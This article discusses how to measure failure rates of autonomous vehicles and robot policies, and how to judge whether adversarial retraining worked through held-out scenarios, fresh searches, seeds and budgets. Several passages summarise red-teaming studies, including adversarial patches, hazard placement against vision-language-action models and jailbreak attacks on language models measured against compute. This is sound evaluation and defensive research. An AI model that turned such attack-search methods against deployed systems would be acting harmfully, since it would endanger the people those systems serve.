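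Robotaxis also drive empty for part of the day, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved and that airbags deploy in an empty car too. Since the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, empty cars probably explain little of the result.

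Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The crash rate doesn't include cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or makes two other cars collide without touching either. Waymo explains that police records also omit such cars when humans drive them. This keeps the comparison fair, but the harm is missing from both rates. The data are also limited because the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

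### What robot papers could take from the vehicle record

Early studies disagreed about how safe autonomous cars were. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that comparisons based on fewer than 20 crashes reached no firm conclusion, and that a 2018 study of 42 crashes found autonomous cars to be 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. The RAVE checklist's fifteen recommendations are meant to prevent such confusion, and robot developers could adopt several of them almost unchanged.

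A report should state its exposure unit, the quantity it divides failures by, and use the same unit for both sides of a comparison. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure.

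The unit can also change how much testing a claim needs. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles, about twice Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. The higher figure counts vehicles instead of deaths and covers only city streets. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that figure, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, compared with 275 million for Kalra and Paddock's benchmark.

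Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Average human drivers are in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would be in about six over Waymo's distance. They would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time, so even a count of two for Waymo would fall just short of the usual standard for significance.

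A robot arm's failures per hour can fall while its failures per pick rise. For example, a retrained policy that works at half the speed could drop fewer items per hour but more per thousand picks. Scanlon and colleagues also advise against quoting the distance or time between failures. Increasing the time between stops from one hour to two prevents one stop every two hours, while increasing it from ten hours to eleven prevents about one every 110 hours, although both are gains of one hour.

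A crash rate depends on which events are counted. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses a benchmark for Cruise, then a robotaxi company in San Francisco, that put human ride-hail drivers at one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' police-reported rate for the San Francisco area is 2.4 per million miles. Much of this gap comes from counting minor contacts, though the drivers and streets also differ. The 2024 study also criticizes the benchmark's makers for using a higher rate for the whole city than the one they had expressed high confidence in for a small part of it. A robot developer can similarly lower a reported failure rate by counting only items that hit the floor and ignoring those the arm fumbles and catches.

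Vehicle studies always have a comparison group, usually local human drivers. Robot papers tend to compare a new policy with an old one, and rarely with the worker or conventional machine that did the job before. A buyer may well care more about how the robot compares with what it replaces.

**Software changes.** Waymo combines the miles of all its software and hardware versions, arguing that smaller samples would be less conclusive and that most of the total miles are recent. This argument was stronger when the fleet was small. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. Average human drivers would have nearly 190 injury crashes over that distance, which would be enough to report the latest quarter separately.

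The problem is worse for adversarial retraining, which deliberately changes how a policy behaves. Hours logged before retraining count as evidence about the new policy only if the developer can show that retraining left the policy's ordinary behaviour intact, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't. A developer should therefore log operating time by version and restart the count after each retraining.

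Waymo keeps a public list of changes to its data. In one entry, it reports that a downloadable file had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although the published rates were correct. In another, it explains that it stopped comparing itself with human drivers on crashes involving any property damage because NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025 and no human data matched the new rules. A list like this lets readers judge whether a company dropped a measure for a good reason.

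### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

California required companies testing autonomous cars to report their disengagements each year, meaning the times when the software handed over control or the test driver took it back. Because crashes are rare, journalists and investors for years used miles per disengagement as a convenient score for ranking companies.

The score depends heavily on the person in the driver's seat. A driver told to take over at the slightest doubt will disengage far more often than one told to wait, even with identical software. Companies could also improve their scores by testing on quiet suburban roads, and they had some discretion over which handovers to report. Worst of all, a company scored better if it left the software in control during a dangerous moment. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements were a poor indication of whether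 a car was ready for commercial use.

An intervention can still be informative if someone works out what would have happened without it. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse such incidents afterwards to see whether the car would have crashed. When a test driver took over at the last moment but the car still crashed, Teoh and colleagues counted it as a crash of the automated system.

Robot trials have the same weakness, because operators stop an arm whenever they feel uneasy. A report could give the rule for intervening, the number of interventions for each reason, and the share that prevented a failure. As in the Toyota trials, the operators should not know which policy is running.

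### Safety cases and numerical targets

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that beating the average human driver is not enough. A fleet could have fewer crashes overall while hitting more pedestrians, or while repeating a dangerous mistake its developer knows about. Koopman was a main author of UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for every claim. UL 4600 sets no maximum failure rate. The developer has to justify its own targets, look for gaps in the argument, and keep checking its assumptions after release.

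A failure rate alone can't show that a system is safe, as the Cruise case illustrates. Cruise had published a favourable comparison of its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, and NHTSA later found that the company had failed to report the crash fully. The crash rate did not measure how the car would behave after hitting someone, or how openly the company would report a crash.

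Waymo agrees that its crash statistics do not establish that its cars are safe enough. It decides whether to release new software by testing it against acceptance criteria, and uses the crash record to check afterwards whether that process worked. Critics can reasonably object that Waymo sets its own criteria, though the company says it has the process reviewed independently.

Outside testers can also supply evidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. Autoware showed six of 14 required driving skills and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. That crash rate is too high for release, but the skills results can help Autoware's developers decide what to fix.

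The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers justify other measures. To demonstrate this rate from driving data alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph.

Machine-safety standards also use failures per hour, but apply the measure to individual safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limiter. ISO 13849 grades these functions by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. Performance level d, which the 2011 standard for industrial robots generally required, covers rates between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Engineers calculate the rate from component reliability and circuit design rather than measuring it in operation.

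These grades don't cover the learned policy. An arm could have an excellent emergency stop and still drop every tenth item. But the stop can limit the harm from a bad policy, so a robot's safety case will usually rely on the stop to prevent severe injuries and on test results to address ordinary failures. The developer then doesn't have to prove by sampling that the policy's collision rate is one in a million.

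### What robot makers publish about hours and interventions

Robot makers have begun to publish data from real workplaces. In November 2025, the humanoid robot maker Figure reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for over 30,000 cars. Figure gave goals of more than 99% correct placement and no interventions per shift, but did not report the total number of interventions. At 99% correct placement, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts.

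In the same month, Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage crates) at a warehouse in Georgia. The announcement did not include how often the robot dropped a tote or needed human help, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from it.

Physical Intelligence, which develops robot policies, reported that one of its robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In the accompanying study, the company also measured success rates and tasks completed per hour, which is more than most makers provide. Even if nobody had to step in during those 13 hours, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate would be one every 4.3 hours. The bound wouldn't apply if the company had picked its best day out of several.

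Hours of operation are even weaker evidence about serious accidents. If no one was hurt in Figure's 1,250 hours, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is still one injury every 417 hours.

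## Whether failures held out from the old search show that retraining worked

Robot makers usually retrain a policy long before it has run for enough hours to show whether its failure rate changed, so evidence that retraining worked has to come from tests. The easiest tests to run use failures that the search has already found. Many researchers train on most of these failure scenarios and hold out the rest. If the retrained policy succeeds in the held-out scenarios, they conclude that it has learned to handle that kind of difficulty and hasn't just memorised particular layouts.

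Other researchers object that all these scenarios, held out or not, come from a search for the old policy's weaknesses. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), whose *RADIUM* method finds and repairs failures in simulation, call old failures stale once the policy has changed. A developer who repairs every one of them can become overconfident while the policy remains vulnerable in other scenarios. RADIUM therefore searches again after each repair and returns the final policy along with failures found by attacking it.

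The two sides are choosing among four tests.

| Test scenarios | Policy the search attacked | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The ones used for retraining | Old | The new policy can handle those exact scenarios |
| Others from the same search, kept out of training | Old | The repair extends to similar scenarios |
| Scenarios from a different search method | Old | The repair extends to failures that the training search may have missed |
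| Scenarios from a fresh search | Retrained | The search found few failures in the new policy within its budget |

Only a fresh search looks for failures that retraining itself introduced.

### Retraining and testing on the same shapes

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that make a policy fail. One of their tasks was to push a USB plug into a socket. Their program pulls on chosen points of a digital model of the plug and keeps the distortions that lower the success rate most. A search runs for ten rounds of ten shapes, with 128 simulated insertions per shape, for a total of 12,800 rollouts.

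The researchers picked two of the bad plugs and retrained a separate copy of the policy on each one plus the normal plug. They then 3D-printed the plugs and ran 40 real insertions for each result in this table.

| Policy | Normal plug | Bad plug A | Bad plug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Retrained on plug A | 85% | 90% | not reported |
| Retrained on plug B | 95% | not reported | 82.5% |

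These gains are too large to be chance, and retraining repaired the failures it targeted. That may be enough for a factory that only has to handle these plugs.

But Goel and colleagues also conclude that such retraining improves robustness without overfitting, and testing a policy on the shape it was retrained on can't show that. Trying each retrained policy on the other bad plug would have taken only 80 more insertions. In another experiment, retraining one policy on five bad plugs raised its simulated success on those five from 31.3% to 81.3%. Training on four and testing on the fifth would have shown whether the policy had learned anything about bad plugs in general. The study doesn't report a new search for shapes that defeat the retrained policies.

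Retraining on plug A also seems to have made the policy worse at handling the normal plug. In simulation, the retrained copy succeeded 87.5% of the time, down from 96%. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large in tests of 128 attempts each. The copy retrained on plug B stayed at 96%.

### Reserved scenarios and exchanged test sets

Zhao and colleagues tested on held-out scenarios and also swapped test sets between search methods. They varied 25 settings of a simulated table, including object positions, lighting, colours and camera position. Each search could try 800 scenarios with four rollouts each, or 3,200 rollouts in total. They kept the scenarios in which the policy had both failed and succeeded at least once, and held out 20% of these for testing. They ran each search three times to see how much its output varied.

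The paper compares three methods of searching for failures in the original policies. Random search tries settings close to the defaults. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, moves its proposals towards the settings that cause the most failures. Q-DEG, the paper's own method, uses CMA-ES but also rewards scenarios that produce an unusual response inside the policy's network, which leads to more varied failures.

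The table shows success rates before and after retraining on Q-DEG's scenarios, for three vision-language-action models.

| Model | Reserved Q-DEG scenarios | Random-search scenarios | CMA-ES scenarios | Default tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 38.03% → 81.81% | 77.38% → 88.09% | 54.98% → 58.00% | 98.40% → 95.60% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47.19% → 69.13% | 56.25% → 78.13% | 45.75% → 75.79% | 96.20% → 93.80% |
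| π0-FAST | 54.83% → 56.13% | 29.15% → 48.73% | 27.90% → 29.82% | 96.80% → 89.60% |

The best result is π0.5's 44-point gain on reserved scenarios from Q-DEG, the search that supplied its training data. The same policy gained only 11 and 3 points on scenarios from the other two searches. Testing only on the reserved Q-DEG scenarios would have made retraining look much more effective.

The other models don't show the same pattern. OpenVLA-OFT gained at least about 22 points on all three sets. π0-FAST gained 20 points on the random-search scenarios but hardly improved on the other two sets, and it lost seven points on the default tasks. When the researchers instead retrained π0-FAST on scenarios from CMA-ES, its success rate on reserved scenarios from the same search fell from 27.90% to 24.81%.

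One possible reason for π0.5's uneven gains is that an optimiser builds each batch of proposals from earlier ones, so many of its scenarios are near copies of each other. If a developer holds out a random fifth of them, the policy may already have trained on scenarios almost identical to those held out. Holding out a whole search run with its own seed would reduce this problem, and holding out whole tasks would reduce it further.

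In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held out two of ten tasks from training. Their search places a hazard, such as a knife, where the arm is likely to hit it or pick it up. They trained a guard instead of retraining the policy. The guard is a small network that reads the policy's internal signals and halts the arm when it predicts danger. On the eight training tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%. On the two held-out tasks, it cut the rate from 98.3% to 46.7%, and the arm's success without hazards fell by 10 points, compared with 4 on the training tasks. The guard clearly learned something general, but results from the training tasks alone would have overstated how well it works.

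Zhao and colleagues also ran a control that more studies should include. They retrained π0.5 on its successes in scenarios drawn evenly from the whole permitted range, without any adversarial search. Its success rate on the reserved Q-DEG scenarios rose from 38.03% to 71.67%, which is more than three-quarters of the gain from retraining on Q-DEG's own scenarios. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice in more varied scenes, and a developer who didn't run this control could easily credit it to the search.

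Like Goel and colleagues, they report no new search against the retrained policies. The 81.81% is good evidence that π0.5 improved where Q-DEG had found it weak, but another 3,200 rollouts of Q-DEG against the retrained π0.5 would have shown how easily the same search could find new failures.

### Failures that would have disappeared anyway

Suppose a policy fails 5% of the time in some scenario. In four rollouts, the chance of at least one failure is

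1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%.

Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of failing each rollout in 800 scenarios, and each scenario is run four times. If a single failed rollout is enough to put a scenario in the failure set, about 148 would enter it. The policy's failure rate in those 148 would appear to be 27%, because they were selected for having at least one failure in four rollouts.

If the same policy runs again in the same 148 scenarios, with four new rollouts in each, about 121 scenarios will show no failures, and the overall failure rate will return to about 5%. A developer who had retrained the policy before the second run could therefore report a repair rate of 81% even if retraining had changed nothing.

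Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens whenever someone selects cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, then measures them again. Holding some scenarios out of training doesn't prevent this, because the developer selected them in the same way. Scenarios found by another search method have the same problem.

The developer can correct for this by retesting the old policy in the test scenarios with new seeds, then comparing the retrained policy with those results instead of the ones from the search. The retest takes as many rollouts as testing the retrained policy. Dropping the scenarios that the old policy passes on the retest would be another selection on partly lucky results, so the remaining scenarios would need another retest.

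A stricter entry rule also helps. A scenario with a true failure rate of 5% produces three or more failures in four rollouts only about once in 2,000 tries. Running more rollouts per scenario helps too. Goel and colleagues faced little risk from regression to the mean because they ran 128 simulated attempts per shape and retested the original policy on the real arm.

Zhao and colleagues' results show this effect. Every scenario in their failure sets had at least one failure in four rollouts, so the original π0.5 succeeded in at most 75% of those rollouts. On the reserved random-search scenarios, however, their table lists a success rate of 77.38% for the original π0.5. They had evidently retested it, and they measured their gains from the new figure. If they had used the search results as the baseline, even an unchanged policy would have seemed to improve.

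The selection rule can also bias results the other way, because it excluded scenarios in which all four rollouts failed. A scenario where the policy nearly always fails could therefore enter the set only after a lucky success, and the policy would tend to do worse on it in the next test. This probably matters most for weaker policies such as π0-FAST. Retesting the old policy corrects for both biases.

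Attacks found by a fresh search also need to be retested. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tests policies that steer several agents to their goals while an attacker distorts what they observe. The researchers attacked each trained policy directly from five random starting points, with 30 episodes per start, and reported the lowest of the five success rates. If the true success rate were 90% from every starting point and all the episodes were independent, the lowest of the five results would average about 83%. Rerunning the most damaging attack on new episodes would remove this exaggeration of the damage. The exaggeration matters less when comparing policies because it affects all of them, and the adversarially trained policies kept their lead.

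### Robots attacked again after retraining

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, ran an experiment that bears directly on the dispute. They trained an adversary to push over a simulated four-legged robot as it walked on flat ground, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. At first, the adversary could push sideways in only one direction. It learned to topple the robot, and the researchers retrained the controller on its attacks. They then trained a new adversary that could push sideways in both directions. It toppled the robot again, mainly with pushes in the direction the first adversary had not been allowed to use.

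The first search allowed pushes in only one direction, so any scenarios held out from it would have contained only those pushes. The retrained controller could have passed every one and still been easy to topple from the other side. Shi and colleagues restricted the search deliberately, but a search can also miss weaknesses by accident. They note that each run of their method tends to settle on a single strategy, even when the controller has several weaknesses.

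Random tests would not have revealed the problem either. Four standard push tests never made the original controller fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made it fall every time. A policy can have a very low failure rate under random pushes and still fall reliably under a well-timed sequence of pushes.

The most encouraging result for adversarial retraining comes from the same study's second controller, which had served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. An adversary that altered the controller's steering commands and shifted its orientation readings by up to 3 degrees made the robot fall, both in simulation and in the real world. The researchers retrained the controller in simulation against an adversary that could also apply small forces to the robot's feet, using that adversary in 5% of cases and random disturbances in the rest.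 New adversaries trained against the retrained controller failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed upright when an operator added pushes. Retraining hardly changed the robot's average joint effort or its accuracy in following commands.

This is much stronger evidence than success against the old adversary would have been, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

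Retraining was less successful in an earlier study. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) includes a game in which one simulated humanoid has to run past another. An adversary trained to block a particular runner won 87% of games. Retraining the runner against that adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. But new adversaries trained against retrained runners won at least as often as the original had.

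However, retraining had changed how the runner failed, which the win rate alone would not show. The original adversary made it fall over without touching it, apparently by moving in ways that disrupted its network. The new adversaries exploited a more ordinary weakness by lying on the ground and tripping it. A runner retrained only against the adversary also lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. Retraining against a mixture of opponents did less damage, raising the normal opponent's win rate only from 48% to 57%.

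Tests on robot arms found a similar gap between old and new attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested patches placed in a robot's view, and optimised new ones against four defended policies on two groups of tasks. In all eight cases, success was 11 to 41 points lower under the new patches than under the old ones. But the ranking of the policies hardly changed, so results under the old patches were a fair guide to which defence was better, though they overstated how well each would withstand new patches.

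Even a policy that meets new attacks throughout training needs to be tested against a fresh attack at the end. The retraining method behind the 41-point drop, from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), keeps updating the patch during training and periodically restarts it from random noise, but a patch optimised afterwards still did far more damage than the old one. Some methods don't renew the attack at all. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) calculates its disturbances once, against the old policy, because repeating the search during training would take a lot of computation. That is reasonable, but it makes a fresh search at the end more important.

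The transfer tests in *RedVLA* help explain why old attacks are usually weaker after retraining. The researchers tuned hazard positions to each of six models and tried every set on all six, with five rollouts per scenario. Each model was most likely to do something unsafe at least once when it faced the positions tuned to it, by 0.7 to 7.7 points over the next most effective set. A retrained policy is in effect a different model from the one the old search attacked, though the two may be similar, in which case the old scenarios will weaken less.

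Dawson and colleagues are right on the main point that a good score on old failures, even those held out of retraining, is weak evidence that a policy has become hard to break. But held-out failures can be used to check whether retraining fixed a specific problem, which a fresh search can't do. If a developer wants to know whether retraining fixed drops in shadow, the right test is to run both the old and retrained policies on shadowed scenarios kept out of training. A fresh search might find a different weakness and leave the shadow problem untested. Developers who claim only to have fixed a known problem can therefore rely on the held-out set, while those who claim greater robustness also need a fresh search.

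### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased result only if the developer hasn't used it to make decisions. Suppose a developer retrains a policy ten times with different settings, and every new version still succeeds half the time in each of 200 held-out scenarios, just as the old policy did. With one rollout per scenario, each version's measured success rate typically varies by about 3.5 points by chance. On average, the best of the ten will score above 55%, and a developer who reports only that version will seem to have made progress.

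Significance tests have the same problem. If the developer tests each version against the old 50% success rate at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one of the ten looks significantly better is about

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the versions, as with several bounds or early checks. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. With ten versions, each has to pass at the 0.5% level. Multiplying each p-value by ten and keeping the 5% threshold has the same effect. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.)

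In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026), an AI agent directly edited a robot policy's network to correct a fault that made the robot miss a block with a hammer and then freeze. The first three edits had little effect or made the robot miss in other ways. In 200 new scenes, the policy succeeded 70.5% of the time with the fourth edit and 56.5% without it. If these are two independent samples of 200, the p-value is about 0.004. Even if the agent had tried all four edits on those scenes, the corrected p-value would be about 0.015, and the improvement would still be convincing. If it had tried 20 edits on them, the corrected p-value would be about 0.07, and the same 14-point gain would no longer be statistically significant.

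The correction works only if the developer can count the versions, which becomes hard over several rounds of retraining. A developer who watches recordings of the reserved failures and then decides which demonstrations to collect next is adapting the policy to the test set, even if no reserved scenario enters the training data. Developers also have a good reason to train on the reserved failures, because *RoboMD* (2024), a study of how to find and repair failures in robot arms, found that retraining on all the selected failures together worked better than adapting to subsets in turn.

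It is safer to divide the failures into three parts before retraining starts. The developer trains on the first part, uses the second to choose between versions, and tests the chosen version once on the third. If the result is disappointing and the developer retrains again, the next report needs new test scenarios. Similarly, once failures from a fresh search enter the training data, the next version needs another search, as the nine rounds of retraining in Go showed.

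A test also stops being a fair measure once a developer uses it to choose among training seeds. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* reports results for three copies of one policy that differ only in their training seeds. Their average success under attack ranged only from 94.6% to 95.1%, but in the worst attack condition they succeeded 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% of the time. A developer who trained three copies and published only the best would report 84.2%. That copy may be better than the others, but the developer would have to attack it again on new episodes to find out.

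## What search effort, seeds and restarts say when few failures are found

If a fresh search against the retrained policy uses its whole budget and finds no failures, the policy may have become very reliable, or the search may have been too short, unlucky or stuck in the wrong region.

Two calculations give an idea of how much could remain hidden. Suppose the policy fails once in 10,000 rollouts and the developer spends 3,200 rollouts, the budget that Zhao and colleagues gave each search, on random scenarios. The chance of seeing no failure is

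(1 − 0.0001)^3,200 = 73%.

Now suppose the developer instead runs an adversarial search from ten independent starting points, and none of the ten finds a failure. The 95% upper bound on the chance that one more restart succeeds is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%.

Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 independent, unsuccessful restarts. Restarts from scenarios that the same search has stored, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, don't count toward the 59 because they aren't independent.

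The 26% is a bound on how often this search succeeds with this budget, not on the policy's failure rate. A good search could succeed every time against a policy that fails in one ordinary pick in a million, because it is steered toward the one bad spot. A search can also keep missing failures that are spread thinly over many scenarios, as in the shadowed-table example. To bound the failure rate, the developer needs random rollouts or importance weights.

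A failure can be rare under random inputs and still be easy for a search program to find. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification category of a yearly contest, in which programs search for inputs that make a simulated system break a stated requirement. In one task, a car's speed must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. With a fixed format for the inputs, ten runs of 1,500 random simulations each never broke the requirement, so the failure rate under random inputs is at most about 0.02%. A program that asks a language model for suggestions broke it on the first simulation in all ten runs. Its prompts kept the original names of the inputs, throttle and brake, and full throttle is an obvious guess.

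### Failures found against budget

Researchers usually report only the final result of a search with a fixed budget, such as AutoAttack's. A curve of failures found against rollouts used is more informative. If the search was still finding new failures when the budget ran out, a larger budget would probably find more. A search that stopped finding them early had either found everything it could or got stuck.

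Software testers have studied such curves in fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers, found problems in all of them, and used more than 50,000 CPU hours to compare two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast. On one image-processing program, the median AFL run had found no crashes after 13 hours and about 40 after 20 hours. On another program, AFLFast led by four crashes to none after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours, and both differences were statistically significant.

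Klees and colleagues therefore recommend running for at least 24 hours and plotting the results over time, so readers can see the result for any shorter run. Their first example also shows that a curve can stay flat for a long time before it rises. Similarly, a hardened Go program looked robust against several weak adversaries until an adversary that trained for longer beat it.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot such curves for attacks on language models, showing the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent. They ran every attack with ten seeds and give 95% intervals. Three attacks on one model all reached 100% success within ten steps, but to reach 50%, one using gradients needed an average of 59 trillion arithmetic operations per request, while one using ready-made templates needed nine trillion.

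One paper records the computation needed as infinite if an attack never reaches 50% success. On one model, an attack that ended at 50% received a finite value and another that ended at 42% received infinity, although a few more steps might have taken the second attack past the threshold. In a robot report, "not reached within 3,200 rollouts" would be clearer than "infinite".

The vertical axis also needs a definition. Klees and colleagues found that nine repairs to a program fixed all 57,142 crashing inputs that a standard method had classed as distinct. Likewise, fifty dropped balls near the same shadow may all have the same cause. A robot developer should group failures by cause before plotting them, and state the grouping rule.

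### Repeating the whole search

One run of a search is weak evidence because the next could give a very different result. When Klees and colleagues tested one program, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast, so comparing those two single runs would have ranked the two tools wrongly. Yet 17 of the 32 papers didn't report the number of runs, and 12 of the 15 that averaged several runs gave no measure of the spread.

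A report should show the result for every search seed, or at least the lowest, median and highest. The spread is especially important when few failures turn up, because a total of three failures from ten searches could mean that three searches found one each or that one search found all three.

ARCH-COMP requires ten runs per requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run, and reports the share of runs that succeeded. The organisers check most of the submitted failures on a separate platform. Ten runs are enough to distinguish a search that nearly always works from one that nearly never does, but a difference between eight successes and five could easily be chance.

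The contest also reports the average number of simulations in successful runs only, which can be misleading. On one task, random testing succeeded in one of ten runs, after eight simulations, while a program called ARIsTEO succeeded in eight of ten, after an average of 204. By that measure, random testing looks 25 times faster. But if the unsuccessful runs used their full budgets, random testing used about 13,500 simulations per success and ARIsTEO about 580.

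Repeated searches can also show whether retraining made a policy harder to attack. Suppose three searches against the old policy all succeed and three against the new one all fail. If retraining had made no difference, the three successes would all be against the old policy one time in 20, which is only borderline evidence. With five searches against each policy and the same pattern of results, the chance is one in 252.

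*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) recommends more runs rather than longer ones when time is short, because the ranking of several fuzzers changed between 10 and 30 runs. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats the advice of Klees and colleagues to make enough runs for a statistical test and to avoid short runs. More runs are probably the better choice for ranking two searches, but a developer who wants to claim that a policy has few failures left also needs long runs, because thirty searches that all stop too early would all find few failures even if many remained.

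The number of failures found also depends on where the search starts. AFLFast found its median of 1,239 crashes when it started from an empty file. On the same program, it found 24 when it started from a small valid file. (Fuzzing researchers call these starting files seeds, but they are unrelated to random seeds.) Similarly, a search for robot failures can start from the default table or a random one, and the report should state which.

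Klees and colleagues also recommend testing fuzzers on programs with known bugs. Robot developers could similarly train a copy of the policy to drop the ball when the lamp is in one particular position, then run the search ten times against that copy. If only two runs find the planted fault, ten unsuccessful runs against the real policy are weak evidence that it has no similar fault.

### Predicting what a larger budget would find

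For a single case with a fixed chance p of success per try, the chance that K independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^K, which shrinks exponentially. But researchers have found that the average over many cases often improves much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why, using data on language models that tried 128 mathematics problems repeatedly and on repeated attacks with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the exponential formula held. For most models, the average success rate over all of them followed a power law:

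−log(average success rate) ≈ aK^(−b).

Once most cases have succeeded, the left-hand side is close to the share that remain.

The cause is that some cases are far harder to break than others. If every robot task has a 50% chance of breaking at each restart of the search, the share still unbroken after K restarts is 0.5^K. If the chances instead vary across tasks, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the share still unbroken is 1/(K + 1).

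| Restarts per task | Unbroken, all tasks equally hard | Unbroken, difficulty spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically none | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% |

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of cases with success chance p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request broke it within the budget, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

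When the average levels off, the remaining tasks aren't necessarily safe, since each may still break with enough restarts. To predict the average at a larger budget, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success chances of individual cases and calculate the curve from it. On synthetic data, the relative error in b was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the average. The calculation assumes that tries are independent and that p stays fixed, so it suits separate restarts better than one long search that adapts to earlier tries.

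Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict something closer to what a developer needs before release, the worst case among many times more queries than anyone has tested. They draw 100 to 1,000 queries at random and estimate, for each one, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. They then convert p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line near the top. Jones and colleagues fit the line

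log(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b,

set the share to 1/n, and solve for ψ. Converting back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

They tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. For the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests about dangerous substances, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. The forecasts came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so if the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the others missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time.

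Several things would have to hold before a robot developer could rely on such a forecast.

- **Random scenarios.** The sample has to come from the distribution that the robot will meet, so scenarios from an adversarial search won't do. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they warn that real attackers may adapt.
- **Measurable failure probabilities.** For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A robot developer would have to repeat each scenario. A hundred rollouts in each of 1,000 scenarios would take Cowling's arm about three and a half years, and would still not separate a failure probability of zero from one of 0.5%.
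- **No separate kind of rare failure.** Suppose the policy fails only when there is a shiny tray on the table, in one scenario out of 5,000. A sample of 1,000 scenarios would miss the tray 82% of the time, and the line fitted to the other scenarios would give no hint of it.

Better estimation could reduce the amount of simulation needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for a single query, which is an input to the forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates in Jones and colleagues' method.

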